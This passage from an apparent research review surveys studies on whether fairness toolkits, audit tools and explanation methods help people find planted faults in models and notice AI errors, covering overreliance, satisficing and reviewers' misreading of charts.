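Many studies use the simple average, so readers should check which version a study used before comparing scores. A low workload score is also ambiguous, because the display may be clear or the reviewer may have accepted everything on it without checking. Reviewers' ratings of their own performance don't show which of these happened, because reviewers can't take into account faults they didn't notice.

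### Watching people work

Time on task is an ambiguous measure because a fast reviewer may be efficient or careless. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work, which helps researchers tell the two apart. Even a handful of participants produce hours of recordings to analyze, so samples are small.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) used this method to study Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which offers more than 70 fairness metrics. Of the 41 practitioners who responded to the recruitment message, 11 completed the study. These 11 had three years of machine learning experience on average and had encountered fairness problems at work, but had never used a fairness toolkit. Before the interview, each spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict which students needed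 extra tutoring, using records of about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. They then explored both toolkits for half an hour, chose one, and tried to assess and improve their model's fairness with it.

Several participants had difficulty before they opened a toolkit. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered that a model can often infer a deleted feature from the remaining ones. The toolkits then influenced how participants framed the problem. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine the question.

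Most participants copied code directly from tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to reason through what their choice of fairness metric or sensitive feature implied. Copying is normal among programmers, but a metric that suits the tutorial's example may be wrong for allocating tutors. A questionnaire could easily have missed this problem, because the copied code ran and participants felt they had finished the task. One participant was uneasy about Fairlearn because they couldn't see how it worked, and relaxed on seeing its dashboard, before anyone had tested whether the dashboard led to better decisions.

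The one-hour interview may have encouraged copying, but 14 of the 24 people who answered a related question in the accompanying survey said they would also look for the fastest available solution at work. That survey had 56 usable responses, and only 21 people finished it.

These results come from people using the 2022 software for the first time, and Fairlearn's developers have since abandoned the dashboard that participants saw. Later studies have addressed different questions. For *From Literature to Practice* (2024), two researchers screened 41 fairness-testing tools and checked the suitable ones against a list of usability criteria, a method that requires no users. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) examined why software practitioners adopt fairness toolkits and found that expected benefits and habit mattered more than enjoyment. Practitioners considered the toolkits effective, but they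 might believe this even if they had copied an unsuitable metric from a tutorial.

### Testing whether people understand the display

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct successor, an experiment that tested what people understood as well as what they felt. The researchers built a dashboard called FairAware for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. They used 10,000 fictional candidates and built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency, much like seeded errors. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers, recruited online, looked for the most disadvantaged group, chose how much weight to give each fairness metric, and investigated the cause of a bias.

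Some of the comprehension test's nine questions asked for facts, some asked people to predict what the dashboard would show, and others asked for an explanation in the person's own words. These require different levels of understanding. For example, FairAware's impact ratio divides a group's rate of vacancy suggestions by the rate of the most favoured group, and a value below 0.8 typically counts as a sign of discrimination. In a hypothetical case where older candidates get suggestions 30% of the time and younger ones 40%, the ratio is 0.75. A participant might remember the 0.8 threshold but be unable to predict that the ratio would rise to 0.86 and pass if the younger group's rate fell to 35%. No older candidate would be better off, and explaining why that could be a problem requires an even better understanding of the metric. Verheyden and colleagues gave nearly half of the points to explanations,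 and made six of the nine questions open-ended because people can guess a multiple-choice answer.

Most participants identified the most disadvantaged group, but the median comprehension score was only 43% after the tasks, up from 40% before them. People who felt they understood the metrics had often been familiar with them beforehand, and this feeling did not correspond to their test scores. Click records predicted neither the feeling of understanding nor the scores. The dashboard gives each group an overall fairness score, so people could find the lowest score without knowing what went into it. That may be enough to flag a problem, but someone setting the weights of the four metrics needs to know what each one means.

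Time on task was the only measure that significantly predicted whether people identified the right group. The participants were online workers who used the dashboard for about 15 minutes after a tutorial, so their comprehension scores may be lower than those of people who use such a tool every week.

### The tools that auditors don't have

Usability tests can only assess tools that exist, and the catalogue of 390 resources by Ojewale and colleagues shows where auditors have few options. The paper's text and summary table give slightly different counts.

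| Stage of an audit | Tools (text) | Tools (summary table) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | 45 |
| Setting and managing standards | 184 | 194 |
| Getting access through the developer | 12 | 13 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | 43 |
| Analysing performance | 116 | 126 |
| Communicating results | 2 | 2 |
| Campaigning for change | 13 | 14 |

In both columns, few tools help auditors obtain a developer's data or act on what they find. Even the 116 performance tools include only two for qualitative analysis. Each column adds up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.

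In 27 interviews, 35 practitioners described problems that a test of a single tool would miss. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and which ones could sensibly be joined. The researchers found no tools designed for managing or processing audit data. Deng and colleagues and Verheyden and colleagues both gave their participants a prepared dataset, as usability studies generally do, so their tests left out the work that takes up most of this auditor's time. Other auditors built their own software because existing tools didn't suit the scale of their work, or because they wanted control over the evidence.

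The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and 22 of the interviews were with people in North America. Some of the gaps may also have closed since 2023.

### Do people check better with a tool they like?

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a system that uses AI to find and summarise research papers and stops at three points until the user approves the output so far. CoSLR is not an audit tool, but its users are in a similar position to an auditor reading an AI-written summary of test results. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 students, researchers and professionals filled in a questionnaire that the researchers had written themselves. Twenty-seven (43%) rated usability highly, and 22 (35%) gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked how far they trusted the summaries and reports without further human checking.

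Islam and colleagues suggest that fluent, responsive software may make people feel less need to check. This is plausible, but their figures don't establish it. They did not report whether the people who liked the system were the ones willing to skip the checking, and the two groups may not overlap at all, since 27 and 22 add up to only 49 of the 63 participants. The study also didn't measure whether participants actually skipped checks, or how many errors the summaries contained. It does show that a compulsory approval step doesn't guarantee that people will want to use it for checking.

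The same questionnaire used participants' opinions in place of measured time savings. Nearly half of the participants said that CoSLR would save them 25% to 50% of their time on a literature review, although none had completed a review with it. The form had no option for saying it would save no time. Participants who trusted unchecked output more also tended to expect bigger savings (correlation 0.30), so the answers may partly reflect general enthusiasm for AI.

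*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared users' opinions with their performance. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. They worked without AI, with an AI that only suggested where arousals began, or with a transparent version that also showed its confidence and the signals behind each suggestion. Each decision concerned a single event rather than the AI as a whole.

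On a ten-point scale, the scorers rated their trust in the transparent AI at 8.8, their own manual scoring at 8.4, and the unexplained AI at 7.3. The gap between the transparent AI and manual scoring is small. Across eight people it totals about three points, which one participant's ratings could account for, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

Whether the AI deserved this trust depends on the standard of comparison. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of marked events that are real with the share of real events that the scorer marked. It runs from 0 to 1. They calculated it for sessions in which scorers first worked alone and then revised their work with either version of the AI.

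| Average F1 score | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Against a consensus of the human scorers | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Against the labels from the AI's training dataset | 0.42 | 0.56 |

By the first standard, the AI didn't help. With it, scorers found 84% of the real arousals instead of 69%, but they also marked more false ones. By the second standard, the scorers improved a lot, because the AI moved their scoring closer to that of the experts who had labelled its training data. Neither standard is clearly right, since agreement between scorers was barely above chance and the consensus came mostly from the participants. An AI judge could likewise make audit reviewers more consistent by moving them towards the views of whoever labelled its examples.

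The scorers also rated the transparent AI easier to check than the unexplained one (8.8 against 7.8), but they took about twice as long with it, so the ratings did not predict checking time. When they had help from the start, the median time was 36 minutes with the transparent AI and 18 with the unexplained one. Some of the extra time may have been useful, because the explanations brought the scorers' work closer to the training labels. The study also required them to engage with the explanations.

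One scorer, who said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, reviewed only the passages it had flagged in one session and finished in five minutes. The AI did well on that recording, and this scorer's total count was the most accurate of the eight. In the sessions that the researchers compared with the consensus, the same scorer's final marks included 75 of the 76 real arousals and 236 false ones. A test with a single recording could therefore have made uncritical acceptance of the AI's marks look like skill.

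### Putting the measures together

Researchers collect several measures at once because each can change how the others should be interpreted. Suppose two groups of auditors use different dashboards to examine the same model, which has ten planted faults.

| | Dashboard A | Dashboard B |
|---|---|---|
| SUS score | 82 | 66 |
| NASA-TLX (simple average) | 35 | 55 |
| Time taken | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
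| Faults found, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| False alarms | 2 | 2 |
| Faults the auditors think they found, out of 10 | 9 | 8 |

A developer who looked only at the first three rows would choose A, even though its users miss half of the faults and believe they have found nearly all of them. But A isn't necessarily the worse display. Its users found 25 faults an hour and B's users found 24, so A's users may have stopped too soon. To find out, the researcher can repeat the test and have everyone work for 20 minutes. If A's users then find eight faults, the dashboard needs something that discourages early stopping, such as a list of the groups they haven't examined. If they still find five, the display is probably hiding the others, and comprehension questions can help identify what people misread.

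A third group should do the same audit without either dashboard, because eight faults would be a poor result if auditors found nine with their usual methods. The material should include several models, some without planted faults, so that auditors can't score well by luck when they accept whatever the tool shows. At least part of the test should start from raw data. The researcher should also record whether auditors opened the underlying evidence and match each auditor's ratings to their results, which would show whether those who like a tool check less.

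Think-aloud sessions are best run before the test, with a few people who won't take part in it, because talking can slow the work and distort both the timings and the workload scores. The System Usability Scale (SUS) is still worth including because auditors who find a tool cumbersome may stop using it, even if it helped them find many faults in the test.

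## Do explanation tools help data scientists find faults in a model?

Explanation tools have helped people confirm a fault they had reason to suspect. There is much weaker evidence that the tools reveal unsuspected faults, and in one experiment, practitioners who had the tools understood a model less well than those who didn't. In most of these studies, people judge a whole model, so their task is closer to auditing than the task in experiments on single pieces of AI advice.

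### Six planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about problems they often faced at work. They then built six of these problems into a dataset, or into questions about it, and watched 11 practitioners work through them. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants used InterpretML's additive model, which shows one curve per feature. The other five used a more complex model with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features.

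| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today | 10 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Badly filled gaps | Entered the age 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
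| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four uneven ranges | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three labels with the same meaning | 1 |

Participants noticed 2.5 problems each on average (the counts in the table imply 2.6). The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The average also overstates how much the tools helped, since people can tell without a chart that 1994 data may be out of date. For the four faults in the data, participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, or a quarter. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

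The age problem shows how people could see a fault and accept it. Filling in missing values with the average is common, and 38 was the average age, but the researchers did this only for high earners. If the data contained 1,000 real 38-year-olds, of whom 300 were high earners, adding 1,000 high earners with a false age of 38 would raise the share of high earners recorded as 38 from 30% to 65%. The model then learns that 38-year-olds are unusually well paid, and its curve for age has a spike at 38. The spike accurately shows how the model treats that age, but the model would overestimate the incomes of real 38-year-olds.

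Turning 38 could not plausibly raise a person's income that much, so the spike at that age was a reason to check the age data. One participant didn't know why the spike was there but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, saw that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" The test used the same altered ages as the model, so the agreement was not evidence that the ages were correct. Counting the people at each age would have been a better check, because it would have shown far too many at 38.

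Some participants trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to the charts. One guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others made little use of their tool because its explanations lacked the content or clarity they had expected.

SHAP itself probably did not cause the problem. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes checking SHAP's explanations by training an additive model on the same data. If that model easily matches the complex model's accuracy, the explanations are generally trustworthy. In this study the additive model was right 90.7% of the time and the complex one 90.4%, which suggests that the problem was mostly how people read the charts.

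### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools. About half saw normal explanations. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa.

Participants were no less confident that the rearranged explanations were reasonable, but they were less confident that the model was. They apparently sensed that something was wrong and blamed the model, although the researchers had changed only the explanations. This is understandable, because a strange explanation from a tool that people believe to be sound is evidence of a strange model. A broken tool could therefore lead reviewers to reject a good model.

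Despite their doubts, participants in this survey who saw rearranged charts rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all conditions, about two-thirds favoured deploying the model, which had planted faults, while 18.3% gave it a low rating and 14.2% were neutral. Few wrote down any suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. One participant with a rearranged SHAP chart used its top features, including marriage and being white, to build an explanation of high income that "makes actual sense".

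The additive model's charts were easier to use than SHAP's. People who used them answered more factual questions correctly (such as which feature ranked third), felt more confident that they understood the charts, and reported a lower workload. They were also more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. The two sets of charts described different models, so these differences may not be entirely due to how the charts presented the information.

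Few people in either group knew what the numbers meant. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two chart types. People who were more confident that they understood the charts did read them more accurately (correlation 0.49), but a reader can identify the third-longest bar, for example, without knowing what its length measures.

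Neither the observation study nor the survey included a group without tools. The 11 practitioners who noticed a quarter of the data faults might have noticed more or fewer with their usual methods.

### The same task without a tool

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the missing group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They split 119 practitioners across five conditions and gave them the census data with two of the earlier faults, the false ages and the duplicated education feature. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove or why the model had misclassified someone.

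Two groups had static charts, from the additive model or from SHAP. Two others had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let them change a person's details and see how the prediction changed. Those in the control group had an ordinary programming notebook and had to find or write code for most of the explanations they wanted.

| Average | No tool | Additive model | SHAP | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
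|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (out of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

People with static charts spent roughly a fifth as long as the control group. The paper describes them as 17% less accurate, but that figure is the percentage-point gap between the control group and the SHAP group. The SHAP group's score was 28% lower than the control group's.

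Participants who used interactive tools were no more accurate than those with static charts, and they found the work harder. They were also no slower, although the researchers had hoped that interactive tools would encourage people to think for longer. One participant said the tool had so many colours, words and toggles that getting any insight out of it felt like a burden.

All four tool groups scored within five points of what random guessing would achieve. Each question had five options and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so guessing would score 40% on average.

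### Bounded rationality and other explanations

Kaur and colleagues attribute these results to bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they often settle for an option that is good enough. Simon called this satisficing. For example, someone buying a coat may take the first one that fits. This usually works well, but it goes wrong when the quick test for "good enough" is a poor one.

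An explanation chart can quickly suggest a plausible but wrong answer. In one question, people saw a chart of a single prediction with the result cropped out and had to work out what the model had predicted. A tempting wrong option was based on the most conspicuous bar, the large negative one for the intercept, which is the model's starting value before it considers any feature. The right answer required adding up the features' positive bars, which together outweighed the negative ones.

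The times, effort ratings and hints for the static charts all fit this account. The types of answer people chose are weaker evidence. Kaur and colleagues had predicted that people with static charts would favour plausible answers over strictly accurate ones, and 138 of their 245 answers (56%) were plausible. But random choices would give 60%, because three of the five options on each question were plausible. The mistakes are better evidence, since Kaur and colleagues report that people went wrong mainly by choosing the visually obvious option and less often by relying on common beliefs about income.

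Satisficing explains the results for the interactive tools less well. The researchers expected these tools to lower effort and raise accuracy, but found neither effect. They suggest that people took shortcuts because the tools were so tiring. That may be true, but hardly any result could contradict the theory if both low and high effort count as signs of satisficing.

The control group had no tool, but its members used three hints each on average, and the hint for the question with the cropped chart contained the same chart that the other groups saw from the start. The experiment therefore compared explanations that people received immediately with explanations that they had to request or produce. It doesn't show that seeing an explanation is itself harmful. The control group also read documentation and wrote code far more often, which may have taught its members about the data.

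Time may also explain the difference. Tool users spent less than a minute on each question, and the researchers didn't test whether they would have caught up if everyone had worked for 20 minutes. Times in the control group had a standard deviation of 17 minutes, so a few very slow participants may account for much of the group's average time.

Motivation may have mattered too. Everyone received the same $25 gift card regardless of score, and people who wanted to finish quickly would probably answer almost at random. Such people should have been equally common in every group at the start. But the control task was the most laborious, and if more of them quit it, the remaining control participants would have been unusually diligent. The researchers saw this risk and provided hints partly to reduce dropout.

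People can also misread an explanation while thinking hard about it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of individual credit decisions, including questions the explanations couldn't answer. Participants generally read the charts correctly, but often invented an answer when the explanations didn't contain one. For example, they treated the shape of one feature's curve as evidence of how important that feature was. Access to more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes.

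Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people what an explanation can't show before offering a more suitable one. In an online study with 316 participants, it made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. Some mistakes therefore seem to come from not knowing an explanation's limits, and extra effort alone wouldn't prevent those. The participants were lay people, but the data scientists who couldn't describe the score axis may have had the same difficulty.

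### Faults that nobody suspects

A spurious correlation is harder to find than the false ages, which produced a visible spike. It is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test data often contain the same cue, so a model that relies on it can still do well in ordinary tests.

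Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose spurious cues. One of their models estimated children's stage of development from hand X-rays. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images for one stage, so that the model learned to predict that stage from the tag. To confirm this, they added the tag to clean images from other stages and checked that the prediction switched to the tagged stage more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% in their normal models.

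They then measured how similar various heat maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the simplest type of heat map.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, against an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 |
| Faulty model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 |

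The heat map highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it, so a reviewer could easily raise a false alarm. Guided backpropagation, whose heat maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights, came closest to the ideal map for the faulty model (0.81) but also produced the strongest false alarm (0.61). *Feature salience* (2026) likewise argues that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

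The last row of the table represents a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps give this reviewer no warning. But 0.37 is only a weak similarity on their scale, so the two models' maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a computed measure to argue that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown spurious correlations. Both papers could be right, because a computer may detect a difference that means nothing to a reviewer, who normally has only one model and no fault-free version to compare it with.

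Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
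|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no method was effective for people who hadn't been warned. This is slightly too harsh, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model at 4. But a 3 is noncommittal, and an auditor who gives that rating may still approve the model. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on something that the user defines with sample images, such as a hospital tag, so the user has to think of the tag before the tool can test for it.

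### Tasks on which the tools helped

The best-known success for explanation tools is an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then saw explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Having a second chance to think about the same classifier may have helped the students a little, but it is unlikely to explain so large a change.

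*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) repeated the wolf and husky task in a much larger study, with 1,150 online participants and three scenarios. Participants studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. Some participants also saw heat maps while studying. The heat maps helped with the wolves and huskies, but no explanation method helped in another scenario, according to a later account in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). Uninformative explanations made people's predictions worse than no explanation did, so the heat maps' benefit didn't come merely from people paying closer attention.

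Whether these tools help also depends on the type of fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that feature attributions could identify a model's reliance on the background of an image, such as snow, but couldn't conclusively separate mislabelled training examples from normal ones. Attribution heat maps highlight regions of the image, and a wrong label isn't in any of those regions.

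These successes may overstate how well the tools work in an audit. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that experiments often show people only cases that contain the fault, whereas a real reviewer has to choose which cases to open. If a spurious cue appears in 1% of images and the reviewer inspects 50 at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains it. Finding one suspicious case may not be enough to establish a fault, either. A practitioner interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) complained that a few bad heat maps don't let you tell a real pattern from noise.

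In a more recent test, described in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) gave 21 people, 14 of them computer science students, a model of Californian house prices with planted faults. Weber had replaced the income figures for a quarter of the more expensive areas and swapped the labels for longitude and number of households. Two participants found one of the faults with SHAP, and one found a fault with LIME, although participants generally felt that they understood the model. The sample was small and mostly inexperienced, and there was again no group without a tool. Weber suggests that experienced developers may use these tools mainly to confirm what they already suspect.

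Some newer tools try to suggest faults that data scientists might not already suspect. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that extracts the moments of a recording that best explain each of a classifier's decisions, uses AI models to describe them, and lists the descriptions that recur. In tests with known correlations, the method reliably exposed cues such as laughter, which one classifier used to detect applause.

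*UNMASK* (2026) uses statistics to test whether a model relies on suspected cues in text. Suppose a film-review classifier may have learned that the word "Spielberg" signals praise. The tool checks negative reviews that contain the word. If the model labels 30% of them positive, compared with 10% of negative reviews without the word, the difference suggests that the model relies on the name. The tool then selects the name for further tests with altered texts.

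Such methods won't catch every fault. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes spurious correlations as a significant challenge, and notes that methods for breaking a model's activations into components often fail on data unlike the training data. A person also has to decide whether relying on a cue on the list is a fault. Laughter may be a useful clue to applause in recordings of stand-up comedy, but a classifier that depends on it could miss applause at a piano recital.

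## When does an explanation help a reviewer notice an error?

Most experiments on this question test AI advice on single cases, and explanations have made little difference on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its answers had no significant effect.

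In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) give an update on generative AI that covers 420 papers. They find the same overall pattern, except that explanations are now associated with larger gains over people working alone. These gains don't show that explanations help people notice errors. If people are right in 60% of cases and the AI in 80%, an explanation that made everyone copy the AI would raise their accuracy by 20 percentage points without anyone noticing an AI error. To test whether explanations help people notice errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the AI is wrong.

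### Two accounts of why explanations fail

According to one account, a plausible explanation makes an answer more credible whether or not the answer is right, and people who see the answer before they have thought about the case tend to stay close to it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, mostly without realizing it. Suppose a reviewer takes 6 minutes to solve a problem, a right answer is worth 20 minutes of the reviewer's time, and the AI is right 80% of the time.

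| Strategy | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes |
| Solve every problem without the AI | 6 minutes |
| Check with an explanation that takes 5 minutes to follow, and solve the problem if the AI is wrong | 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2 minutes |
| Check with an explanation that takes 1 minute to follow, and solve the problem if the AI is wrong | 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 minutes |

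This reviewer will accept every answer unless the one-minute explanation is available. The same arithmetic implies that people check less as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time, accepting everything would take 1 minute per problem and the quick check would take 1.3 minutes, so the reviewer would skip even the one-minute explanation.

Fok and Weld make the related argument that a useful explanation helps the reader check the model's answer. They compare it to the solution of a graph-colouring puzzle, which may take a very long time to find but is quick to check. Most explanations don't make checking this easy. If a tool highlights the words that led a model to call a hotel review fake, the reader learns something about the model but still can't tell whether the review is fake.

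The two accounts predict different results when the AI is wrong. If explanations persuade, any plausible explanation should make people accept more wrong answers. If the effect depends on how much effort checking takes, an explanation that is hard to follow should change nothing, and one that makes checking quick should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, especially on harder tasks.

### Mazes

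Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the screen also highlighted a path to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and, in an exploratory analysis, were more accurate. The researchers had also predicted fewer accepted errors in medium-sized mazes, but didn't find this. When they replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right…"), which are tedious to follow, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as those who saw no explanation. This is evidence against the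 persuasion account, under which they would have accepted more. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

However, the design favoured the view that people catch more errors when checking takes less effort. Every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake, but a language model's argument for a wrong answer rarely does. The researchers also deliberately removed influences on trust, for example by not telling people how accurate the AI was, so persuasion had less chance to affect the results.

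Fok and Weld looked for the same pattern in earlier research. Their table of past results has 29 entries, and in five of them explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld classified the explanation as letting people verify the answer in only those same five entries. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they classified the explanations after the results were known. They classified written reasoning about law school admission questions as not allowing verification, and a later experiment with such questions had a different result.

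### Visual puzzles and logic questions

That experiment is one of three in Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence didn't change when they saw the answer but rose from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 after the explanation. The explanation made people surer without making them more accurate, as the persuasion account would predict, but it didn't make them accept more wrong answers.

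The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. Each student had ten problems, and the AI was wrong on four of them.

| | Visual puzzles: accepted right answers | Visual puzzles: corrected wrong answers | Logic questions: accepted right answers | Logic questions: corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with a written explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
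| AI's answer with its probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80 errors, while those who read a fluent explanation corrected 13 of 80. The test across all four groups with AI help narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The probability and explanation groups also saw answers from different models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

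The measure probably understates how often people noticed an error. A student had to reject the AI's answer and also pick the right one out of eight, and students without any AI help solved only 25% of these puzzles. Some may have realised that the AI was wrong and then chosen another wrong answer. An auditor who only has to flag a suspicious output would not need to find the right answer.

On logic questions from the law school admission test, students who saw the AI's explanations had the highest rates of both accepting its right answers and correcting its wrong ones. Students who saw only the AI's answer accepted 62.5% of right answers and corrected 27.5% of wrong ones. With explanations, 72.5% of students' final answers were right, compared with 60% of the AI's answers. If the explanations had only persuaded students to agree with the AI, they would have lowered the share of errors students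 corrected.

The effort needed to check an explanation can explain the difference between the two tasks. A reader can compare a written argument directly with the passage it is about, but has to translate a verbal description of shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this too, and add that the probabilities were less useful for the logic questions because the model often gave high probabilities to its wrong answers. They can't separate these causes because the two tasks also used different models and explanations, and they conclude that no single kind of support was consistently best. Even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

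### Explanations that increase agreement

In other experiments, explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The AI was right on 7 of the 12, about as often as an average participant. One group saw only the advice. The other three also saw either a SHAP heat map, the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, or those two photographs with heat maps on them.

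| Explanation | RAIR (wrong first answers corrected) | RSR (right first answers kept) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 89% | 67% |
| Heat map | 33% | 84% | 66% |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 79% | 65% |
| Both | 50% | 73% | 63% |

People who saw similar photographs accepted more good advice than those who saw only heat maps, but they also gave up more of their own right answers than those who saw no explanation. Both differences were significant when the researchers pooled the two groups that saw photographs. No kind of explanation significantly improved reliance over advice alone.

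The photographs did help people predict what the AI would answer. In a second task that tested this, participants did 34 percentage points better with good example photographs than with good heat maps when the AI was wrong. Predicting an AI's answer is evidently different from judging whether it is right. A photograph of a similar-looking bird makes the AI's suggestion seem plausible, and the photographs had no species labels that people could have used to check it.

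Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had little chance of checking the answers. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The last column of the table shows d′, calculated here from the paper's acceptance rates, which measures how well people told correct answers from wrong ones.

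| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

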